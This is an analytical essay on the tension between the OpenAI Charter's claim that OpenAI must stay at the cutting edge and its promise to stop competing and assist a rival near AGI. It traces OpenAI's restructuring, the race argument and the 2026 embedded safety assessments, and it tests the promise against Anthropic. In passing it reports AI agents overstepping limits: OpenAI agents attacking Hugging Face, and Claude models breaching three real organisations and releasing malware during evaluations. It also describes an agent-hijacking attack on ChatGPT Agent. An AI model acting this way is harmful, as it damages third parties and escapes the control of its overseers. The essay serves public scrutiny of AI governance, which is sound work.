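# The OpenAI Charter's cutting-edge claim and its promise to stop competing and assist

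## The OpenAI Charter and the two clauses in question

The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles, a little over 400 words long, that OpenAI published on 9 April 2018. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, roughly, AI that does most paid work better than people do. Two of its sentences are hard to reconcile. In one, OpenAI states that it must stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective. In the other, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a certain kind of rival, and to help it instead, if that rival comes close to AGI first.

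The first sentence gives OpenAI a reason to keep pace with every other laboratory and to spend what that requires. The second commits it to stop competing under one condition. Whether the second limits the first matters in practice because the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote the Charter into the terms on which they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025.

### What the Charter contains

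OpenAI introduces the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission, and says it refined this strategy over the previous two years with comments from people inside and outside the organisation. It then states the mission, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and sets out the principles under four headings.

Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. "Long-term safety" covers research on making AGI safe and the promise to stop competing. "Technical leadership" contains the sentence about the cutting edge. Under "cooperative orientation", OpenAI commits to work with other research and policy institutions, and says it expects to publish less of its research in future because of safety and security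 concerns. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but in its June 2026 policy agenda OpenAI (2026) named five newer principles as its guide, and these omit the promise to stop competing.

The Charter's mission sentence defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system meets this definition by doing paid work better than people and largely unsupervised, whether or not it reasons as people do or has any experiences. OpenAI did not specify whether "humans" means typical workers or the best in each trade, whether physical labour counts, or whether "most" refers to occupations, tasks or the money people earn from them. It also did not name anyone to judge when a system meets the definition. OpenAI still used the same wording in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general.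 The gaps matter for the promise to stop competing, because judging whether a project is close to AGI requires some view of what would count as AGI.

The Charter's next sentence says that OpenAI will try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". On this wording, OpenAI can carry out its mission either by building AGI or by helping someone else build it. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), published a day after the Charter, left out the second option and described the new mission simply as developing AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The quotation comes from Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, so opponents selected it, but it fits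 what OpenAI wrote in 2018.

The Charter also counts OpenAI's mission as fulfilled if its work aids others in achieving safe AGI. Read literally, this does not cover a rival that succeeds with no help from OpenAI. That gives some purpose to the promise to assist as well as stop competing, because OpenAI's help would bring the rival's success within the Charter's description of a fulfilled mission.

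OpenAI also writes, under the first heading, that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary is someone whom the law obliges to act in another's interest. The directors of an ordinary company owe such duties to the company and its shareholders. By naming humanity, OpenAI told future investors that they would come second. It had a reason to tell them early, because in the next sentence it says that it expects to need "substantial resources". It also promises there to minimise conflicts of interest that could get in the way of broad benefit. The phrase does not settle what a court would enforce, but it is close to the legal position of the nonprofit at the top of the organisation. In the agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, both sides accept that the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, to its mission and to its "public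 beneficiaries".

### The two clauses

In the cutting-edge claim, OpenAI writes that to be effective in addressing AGI's impact on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. This is a causal claim that an organisation without frontier systems would have too little influence, and OpenAI offers no evidence for it in the Charter. OpenAI does not promise to be at the frontier. The closest it comes is in the next sentence, where it says it will "strive to lead" in areas that fit its mission and expertise, which is a narrower ambition than leading everywhere.

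In the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI expresses concern that the late stage of AGI development will become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" but gives, as an example of a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

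In the cutting-edge claim, OpenAI says what it believes it needs, and in the promise to stop competing and assist, it says what it will do. An organisation can hold such a belief and make such a promise without contradicting itself if the belief concerns a means and the promise concerns the point at which somebody else is better placed to reach the same end. The mission sentence supports that reading, but OpenAI did not spell it out. It put the two clauses under separate headings, did not rank the headings, and used no "except" or "notwithstanding" to connect the clauses. A reader who starts from the cutting-edge claim can fairly object that if OpenAI stopped competing, it would give up what it says it needs to be effective. The reply has to be that assisting the leader is also effective. The word "aids" in the mission sentence points that way, but nothing else in the Charter develops the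 idea.

### Why the Charter is not a corporate charter

The OpenAI Charter is a document that OpenAI posted on its website. AGORA's *OpenAI Charter*, an entry in an online archive of AI governance documents, lists it as the work of a private-sector company. Lawyers often use "charter" to mean a certificate of incorporation, which founders file with a state to create a corporation and fix its purpose, but the OpenAI Charter is not that kind of document.

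Jonathan Levy, OpenAI's incorporator, filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, more than two years before the Charter. OpenAI attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), with which it registered as a charity in California. The certificate sets up a nonprofit corporation exclusively for charitable or educational purposes, with the specific purpose of funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. According to the certificate, that technology "will benefit the public", and the corporation will seek to release it as open source "when applicable". The certificate rules out private gain and irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to these purposes. If the corporation dissolves, what remains after its debts must go to another charitable body or to a government for public use. The certificate does not mention AGI, the cutting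 edge, or stopping competition with a rival.

OpenAI's statements of its mission have also varied from document to document. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), a *Fortune* article, gives the wording in each annual tax return. The mission in the early returns is to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and the Charter's sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity appears only in the 2024 return. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) attributes that mission to the nonprofit's incorporation in 2015, although the certificate of that year does not contain those words. The certificate had been updated at least in part by October 2025, since the California agreement refers to the nonprofit's mission "as currently codified" in the certificate.

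Even careful documents use "charter" for different things. In its 2025 letter to California, OpenAI cites "the Nonprofit's Charter" as the source of its mission, and only the footnote shows that it means the page on its website. The California agreement uses "OpenAI Charter" for the principles and "PBC Delaware charter" for the operating company's certificate of incorporation, which are easy to confuse. Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, had wanted the stop-and-assist clause back, and its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomes the clause's return as part of the 2025 settlement. But the *Statement* points out that the clause would have to be in the operating company's certificate of incorporation to bind that company legally, and that it is not there.

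### The organisations behind the name

"OpenAI" has referred to different legal entities at different times. The first was OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit founded in 2015. It had no shareholders, and its founders expected to fund its research with donations. By 2018, according to OpenAI's letter to California, the board had concluded that donations could never cover the cost of computing power. As an example, OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

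In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a company that could take investment and that it called "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which OpenAI set at 100 times the investment for its first backers, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and most of the staff, around 100 people, moved into it. OpenAI said the company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims, and that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting that obligation first, even at the cost of their financial stake.

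This arrangement lasted until 2025. OpenAI had proposed ending the nonprofit's supervisory role, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware looked into the plan. An attorney general is a state's chief law officer and supervises charities on the public's behalf. In California, this includes ensuring that charities follow their articles of incorporation and protecting their assets. Delaware's attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which the state's Department of Justice identifies in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity".

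After talks with both offices, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control. The new structure took effect in October, and Taylor (2025), who chairs the board, described it on the board's behalf in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and others affected by the company's conduct, except on questions of safety and security, where they may consider only the mission. The new structure removed the caps on profit, and investors now hold ordinary shares.

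The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time, but it owns a minority of the equity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it held 26% of the PBC when the deal closed, a stake worth about $130 billion, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees, former employees and other investors. The 74% that Gioino describes as control ceded by the nonprofit is the other shareholders' portion of the equity.

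There are two reasons not to make too much of that power. Not For Private Gain notes that the other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds majority, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. And at the outset, every member of the Foundation's board except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, though one more was due to leave it within a year.

The Charter's "we" has therefore changed meaning. In 2018 the nonprofit ran the laboratory and made the promise. Today the PBC trains the models, sells them and competes with other developers, so it is the PBC that would have to stop competing and assist. The Foundation, which inherited the nonprofit's duties as a charity, chooses the people who would decide whether to do so.

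## The claim that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge

The cutting-edge claim is one sentence in the Charter. OpenAI has since built a longer argument on it, the frontier rationale, which it has used to justify its for-profit subsidiary, its partnership with Microsoft and its 2025 restructuring. The argument has the following steps.

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not OpenAI does.
2. An organisation needs frontier systems, meaning systems about as capable as any that exist, to have real influence over how AGI turns out.
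3. Frontier systems take very large amounts of capital.
4. Capital on that scale comes from investors, who expect returns and want to see products that earn money.
5. So commercial growth serves the mission.

The Charter fully states only the premise about influence. On capital, OpenAI writes that it expects to need substantial resources but gives no figure. It does not say that AGI is inevitable, but it assumes that others are trying to build it, since it worries about a race and plans for a rival getting close first. The Charter does not mention investors' returns or products. The nearest passage is the promise to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, where OpenAI treats private financial interests as a hazard.

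The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that are not on the list. The first is that OpenAI would use its influence well, which it promises to do in the Charter. The second is that OpenAI's presence at the frontier does not itself make the outcome worse, for instance by speeding up its rivals, which the Charter does not discuss. Even if both assumptions hold, the premises support only as much growth as frontier systems require.

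### What "on the cutting edge" means

OpenAI did not claim that it needed to be first to AGI. Several laboratories can be on the cutting edge at the same time, and the mission sentence and the stop-and-assist clause both allow for somebody else getting there first. OpenAI aimed to lead in the areas that fit its mission and expertise, not in every area, so it could keep to that aim and still leave whole markets to its competitors. The aim applied to the period before AGI, when OpenAI already expected AI to have broad effects on society.

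The Charter does not mention commercial size, and OpenAI's history shows that a small organization can have high research standing. In March 2019 OpenAI was still small and had no commercial product, but it could point to what it called breakthroughs in language, robotics and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

These differences affect how much money the argument can justify. A laboratory that has to be first must stay ahead of the best and count every advance by a rival as a loss, while one that has to stay on the cutting edge must only keep up with the best.

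The claim also rests on a narrow comparison. OpenAI weighed building models against advocacy alone and did not consider organisations that test other companies' models, write technical standards or regulate. Such organisations can work without frontier models of their own.

### The founders' emails on Google and money

The premise that AGI is coming regardless is older than OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk, who became a co-founder, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This goal went further than the Charter, which claimed three years later only that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online collection.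 The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) reproduces more of it, including Altman's suggestion that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while its staff earned startup-like pay if the project worked.

Money became the main difficulty in 2017. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, its response to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) recalls that its leaders began that year to calculate how much computing power AGI might take. They concluded that they needed billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise as a nonprofit. Musk also sent his colleagues an article about China's AI strategy that year, and NBC Bay Area reports that Brockman replied that OpenAI's path from 2018 would have to be a for-profit combining AI research and hardware. Talks about such a company broke down in the autumn. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted majority equity, absolute control and to be chief executive,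 and OpenAI refused because control by one person would go against its mission. Musk left the board in February 2018, two months before the Charter. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

OpenAI therefore had sums of this size in mind when it wrote of substantial resources in the Charter. But it chose which emails to publish, and Musk's side has published material of its own. Fortune (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in the January order that sent the case to trial, quoted a private note from September 2017 in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk had cherry-picked from the notes and that they read very differently in context. A wish to be rich does not make an estimate of computing costs wrong, and Musk, on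 the other side of the dispute, thought the sums were at least as large. But the people who judged how much capital the mission needed stood to gain from a high estimate, which is a reason for someone without a stake to check it.

### How OpenAI has used the argument

When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, it added the need for investors to its argument. It wrote that it had learned that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computing power, and that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. It thought it could create the most value by working exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products", and it hoped to work out how to pay investors once it had created safe AGI. That October, as Vanian (2019) reported, Altman told a conference in San Francisco that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit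 had ever raised. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion.

In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) explained that by 2020 it had to show its technology could earn revenue before AGI in order to raise more money, so it built its first product. It added that selling the product taught it how different safety in the real world is from what it had expected in the laboratory. This second justification is a serious point in favour of products because it does not depend on the money they bring in. However, it supports releasing systems widely enough to learn from them, which may take far less than building the largest possible business.

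In the same post, OpenAI argued that it had to replace the capped-profit company with a PBC that issued ordinary shares. It wrote that investors wanted to back it but needed conventional equity at the scale of funding it required. As evidence of what continuing the mission would take, it cited the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were then investing in AI.

This changed what OpenAI meant by enough capital. In 2019, according to the same post, it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. However rough, that estimate was for a single project, so OpenAI could in principle have raised that amount and stopped. By 2024 it was measuring its needs by its rivals' spending, which can keep rising, including when they try to keep up with OpenAI. OpenAI also wrote that it had come to see the mission as "a continuous objective" rather than building one system. On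 that view, it would still need capital after building AGI.

The fullest version of the argument is in the letter that OpenAI's lawyers sent to California's attorney general in May 2025. In their account of OpenAI's founding, they quoted the cutting-edge sentence right after the mission, although the Charter came later. They then wrote that Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion, that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and that Google planned to spend $75 billion. If OpenAI could not compete with such companies, they argued, AGI might end up in the hands of a few people and firms with no charitable mission. They added that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on OpenAI changing it soon.

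The lawyers argue that OpenAI should be at the frontier, even though others are already there, because it has a charitable mission and its rivals do not. That argument depends on how much control the nonprofit has over the business. Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the PBC would have run its operations while the nonprofit turned to charitable projects in health care, education and science. This would have weakened the one feature that set OpenAI apart from xAI, which the letter describes as a PBC without a charitable mission. OpenAI had dropped that part of the plan by the time of the letter.

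When OpenAI announced that change of course, it gave another reason to raise money. It wrote that people wanted far more AI than it could supply and that it had to limit their use. It described ChatGPT as one of the most direct fulfilments of its mission that it could imagine. On this reasoning, serving more customers is itself the mission, rather than a way to pay for research. The cutting-edge claim does not support this reasoning, because it concerns influence over AGI's effects on society, and a company could serve billions of people with models well behind the frontier.

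### Whether a frontier laboratory speeds up the race

Critics of the cutting-edge claim object that a laboratory that joins a race to steer it also speeds it up. OpenAI has conceded part of this. In its December 2024 post, it wrote that competition in AI was vibrant partly because of its own progress, and it presented this as a success because its example could inspire others to advance the mission. In 2025, its lawyers cited the spending of rivals, including a company that an OpenAI co-founder started after leaving.

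None of this shows that AGI would never arrive without OpenAI. The premise that AGI will come anyway can be true without settling when it comes. If OpenAI's presence brings AGI forward by some years, that uses up the time for safety precautions that OpenAI said in the Charter it was worried about losing.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines racing to AGI more generally, mainly by states. It defines racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI before others drive one's decisions about AI development. It first presents the situation as supporters of racing see it, which is a prisoner's dilemma between two players. If neither races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

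They argue that the table is wrong in two ways. First, racing raises the chance of disasters that would also hit the winner, including losing control of an AI system with the wrong goals and a preventive war by a state that fears falling behind. Second, each player can influence whether the other races, through cooperation or deterrence, but the table treats the other's choice as fixed. They accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race.

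OpenAI's defenders can build on that concession. *Not for Private Gain* notes that in 2015 Google already owned DeepMind, the leading laboratory and the only large one openly trying to build AGI. A small nonprofit could not have stopped DeepMind by staying out of the field. This reply was strongest when OpenAI was small. Other firms now race to match OpenAI, so it has much more effect on how fast they go. The more influence OpenAI claims to have gained from being at the frontier, the harder it is for OpenAI to argue that the pace would be the same without it.

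Defenders also argue that safety research needs frontier models. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the argument, results from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones, and capable models may eventually do some of the research themselves. If that is right, slowing down would slow safety research too. But the argument only supports a laboratory that uses its frontier models for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that in 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, and they cite a report that OpenAI broke its commitment to give that work 20% of the computing power it had secured.

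### Influence without frontier models

Government testing bodies are the clearest counterexample to the premise that influence requires frontier capability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute examine frontier models but do not build them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's staff found two new security flaws and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI credits this kind of work with improving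 security. Two months later, its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that independent assessments play a "critical role".

The reply is that CAISI could influence OpenAI only as far as its access allowed, and OpenAI had voluntarily given it early use of the product. CAISI changed the security of a product that OpenAI had already decided to build.

OpenAI's arrangements with outside assessors in November 2026 are a better test, because these assessors work inside the company. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for safety risks, investigated the attack with a researcher from another nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in all, and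 so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. In September Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, pledged to give independent evaluators the access an employee has, and Altman promised the same.

On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors. The terms are in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and in the assessors' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

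| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
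| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Several safety researchers said this was much less than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, makes similar criticisms.

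The rules on publication are less one-sided than the rules on access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but notes that none of the four is meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

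These assessors build no frontier models, yet they can see unreleased models and training data and publish what they find, which is much more than advocacy would get them. But OpenAI chose the training run, the staff and the length of each visit. This supports a weaker version of the cutting-edge claim, that whoever builds the systems controls who may examine them. It does not follow that a safety-minded organisation has to build its own systems, because a legislature could require the access that OpenAI now grants by agreement. Outside evaluators can help bring about such a law. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research prompted calls for new regulation. Government pressure has already had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as writing that the assessments support its commitments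 under a White House accord.

### Whether the argument has a stopping point

The frontier rationale has no limiting principle, meaning no rule for when it stops applying. Its premises are that OpenAI needs certain things, with no indication of how much of each. The only limit is the frontier itself, which moves whenever a competitor advances. A board that accepted the argument could therefore approve almost any fundraising round, product or increase in pace that helped OpenAI keep up.

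In 2019 OpenAI addressed this by setting limits that did not depend on the argument. It had nonprofit control and caps on returns, which lasted until 2025, and it barred directors with a financial stake from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. It also wrote that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a competitive race, even if investors got nothing. The December 2024 post and the May 2025 letter make the same case for capital without mentioning the promise to stop competing.

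*Not for Private Gain* quotes the cutting-edge sentence with approval and agrees that nobody is better placed to make AGI safe than the organisation that builds it. It objects to giving up nonprofit control in exchange for capital, arguing that no amount of money would serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as control over one of the world's leading AI companies. This implies that OpenAI should refuse capital that would require the nonprofit to give up control, but it does not limit speed, because a laboratory fully controlled by a nonprofit could still race.

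### What evidence would support the claim

OpenAI's frontier position has given it influence over safety only if its frontier systems led another developer or a government to act more safely than they otherwise would have. That gain must also outweigh any haste OpenAI added. In December 2024, OpenAI said its own progress was partly responsible for vigorous innovation on safety elsewhere. To establish this, OpenAI would need to identify a practice it introduced, a competitor that later adopted it, and some sign that the competitor was responding to OpenAI.

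The embedded assessments come close to that pattern with the roles reversed, since Anthropic made its pledge first and Altman followed. He probably would not have matched the same pledge from a think tank, so the episode is some evidence that frontier laboratories can influence one another. It also shows that this influence can come from a laboratory other than OpenAI, and that a company can match a promise in public and then deliver less.

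OpenAI's agreements with the American and British institutes could be another case. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign, and if others accepted government testing because OpenAI had, that would support the claim.

OpenAI has the most influence over its own models, so how it handles them also matters. California sued the company in November 2026, and ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses it of a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. He describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they hold up, the growth that was supposed to give OpenAI influence over safety will have made its own systems less safe. The opposite result would be Apollo or METR finding a serious fault in an unreleased model, OpenAI holding the model back at a cost to its business, and other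 developers doing the same with theirs.

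## What would trigger the promise to stop competing, tested on Anthropic in 2026

The frontier rationale gives OpenAI no point at which to stop competing, but OpenAI said in the Charter that it would stop in one situation, if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI "before we do". The obvious candidate in late 2026 was Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, founded by former OpenAI employees. It was about level with OpenAI on independent tests and had higher revenue.

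Whether Anthropic meets the condition depends on both what Anthropic is like and what OpenAI meant by the condition's terms. OpenAI defined only one of those terms, AGI.

### What each term requires

OpenAI did not say whose values a rival must share. "Value-aligned" describes the project, not the AI it builds, so it most naturally means that the project's leaders share the Charter's stated goals of AGI that benefits everyone, no harmful uses and no undue concentration of power. It is unclear how much more the term requires. If a sincere mission statement is enough, most large AI developers qualify. If the project must also put humanity ahead of its investors, as OpenAI said in 2018 that it did, perhaps no company with shareholders qualifies. OpenAI's own PBC might not qualify, since its directors must weigh shareholders' interests on everything except safety and security.

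"Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, so a project could take risks seriously and still handle them badly. But the promise is meant to prevent a rushed race, which suggests a fuller meaning. If OpenAI stopped competing, the leading project would have more time, and the promise would achieve its purpose only if the project spent that time on safety. A sensible test is therefore whether the project would slow down once it faced less competition. OpenAI did not require the rival to be safer than OpenAI.

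A laboratory could meet the "comes close to building AGI" part of the condition with a model it never releases, because the phrase refers only to building a system. Outsiders might not know.

"Before we do" could mean that the rival gets close to AGI while OpenAI is still some way off, or that the rival looks likely to build AGI first, even if OpenAI is also close. Both readings give the same result when one laboratory is far ahead. But if two laboratories are level, a rival that got close a few months earlier would meet the condition on the first reading and might not on the second.

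OpenAI also hedged its example of a trigger, writing only that a "typical" one "might be" odds above 50% that the rival succeeds within two years. Because this is only an example, a rival with a 45% chance could trigger the promise, and OpenAI could say that a rival with a 55% chance had not.

OpenAI also named no judge, measure or procedure for deciding whether a rival has met the condition. By default OpenAI decides, although it is the company that would have to stop competing, and few others could ask a court to overrule it. OpenAI did accept an outside check on a similar judgement when money depended on it. Its partnership with Microsoft long included a clause under which, as Willison (2026) describes it, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify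 any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Willison wrote that the clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

In November 2026, OpenAI published protocols for its embedded assessors that cover how to set the scope of an assessment, resolve disputes, disclose conflicts of interest and publish results. These show that OpenAI can write rules for outside judgement, but it has not written any for the promise to stop competing.

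### The two-year example in numbers

In OpenAI's example, a project is close to building AGI when its chance of doing so within two years is above 50%. The median forecast for that project would then be less than two years away, so in December 2026 it would have to fall before December 2028. If the chance of success were the same in both years, it would have to be above about 29% a year, because a 71% chance of failing each year leaves roughly a 50% chance of failing in both.

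The table applies the example to four imaginary situations.

| Chance of building AGI within two years | Does any rival pass 50%? | Is that rival ahead of OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| One rival at 55%, OpenAI at 30% | Yes | Yes |
| One rival at 60%, OpenAI at 60% | Yes | Undecided |
| One rival at 45%, OpenAI at 10% | No | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Three rivals at 25% each, OpenAI at 25% | No | No |

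Suppose a rival has a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 30% chance. This is a clear case for triggering the promise, but it is less one-sided than it looks. If the two efforts are independent, and each is equally likely to have finished first when both succeed, the rival has about a 47% chance of building AGI first in that period and OpenAI about 22%. There is just under a one-in-three chance that neither succeeds. OpenAI would stop competing with a project that was more likely than not to succeed within two years, but had slightly less than an even chance of being first.

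If OpenAI and a rival each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, the rival would meet the Charter's example of a trigger, but it would be unclear whether it had come close "before we do." Settling that would require knowing when each laboratory's chance passed 50%, and no forecast is that precise. If the rival had made the same promise to OpenAI, each might be obliged to help the other.

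A rival with a 45% chance of success does not meet the example when OpenAI's chance is 10%, even though OpenAI has almost no prospect of catching up. Because OpenAI hedged the example, it could still decide that the rival was close enough and stop competing. That would fit its reason for making the promise, but the wording does not require it to.

If three rivals each have a 25% chance of building AGI within two years, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. AGI within two years is then more likely than not, yet no single project has the better-than-even chance in OpenAI's example. Independence is a generous assumption, because the laboratories use similar methods and hardware, and an obstacle that stops one may stop them all. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 25%. Either way, OpenAI's example fits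 one rival pulling clear of the rest much better than it fits a close race between several, even though OpenAI said it was worried about a close race.

The result can also depend on who makes the forecast and how they combine their views. Suppose five experts put a rival's chance at 20%, 30%, 45%, 80% and 90%. Their average of 53% meets the example, but their median of 45% does not. OpenAI did not say whether to use the average or the median.

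"Success" is ambiguous too. It most naturally means building AGI, but it could also mean building AGI that is safe and beneficial, which is OpenAI's mission. If a project has a 70% chance of building AGI within two years, and a 70% chance that the AGI is safe if built, its chance of success in the second sense is 49%, just under even. The second reading would make OpenAI more reluctant to help a reckless leader, but the promise already applies only to a "safety-conscious" project.

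### Anthropic's values and safety record

Anthropic's stated purpose is close to OpenAI's. Its founders set it up as a public benefit corporation to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's board reportedly approached it about a merger in 2023, which suggests that the directors then did not see its aims as opposed to OpenAI's.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing five principles for federal legislation that would bind Anthropic itself. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and would have to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was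 too dangerous. The law would also require companies to admit embedded assessors, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. A company that wanted only to win would have little reason to propose a regulator that could block its products. A sceptic could answer that the rules might also protect Anthropic's position, because a large company can bear their cost more easily than a small one.

The Charter's commitment against undue concentration of power is harder for Anthropic to satisfy. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, in what UA.News calls the largest initial public offering in history. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on the offering, forecast that Anthropic's annual revenue would reach $636 billion by 2030, according to Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, a Russian-language account of an article in *The Economist*. Investors will expect that growth. But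 the same article puts OpenAI's own 2030 target at $446 billion and its valuation at $1.3 trillion. If OpenAI ruled Anthropic out because of its size and outside investors, it would have to explain why the same objections did not apply to itself.

The evidence on safety is more mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer unilaterally hold back from developing a model simply because it did not yet know how to make it safe. This bears on the condition because OpenAI would be standing aside to give somebody time for precautions, and Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to take that time on its own.

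One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. OpenAI's promise would remove part of that problem, since one of Anthropic's main competitors would stop racing it, but Google and others would remain. The policy change therefore shows how Anthropic expects to behave while others compete, and only partly how it would behave with OpenAI's help.

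In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package that one of the models released ran on 15 systems. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this itself, but it was a serious failure, because the tests were part of its safety work and for months it did not keep them away from real targets. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came to light the same month, so neither company can point to the other as the bad example.

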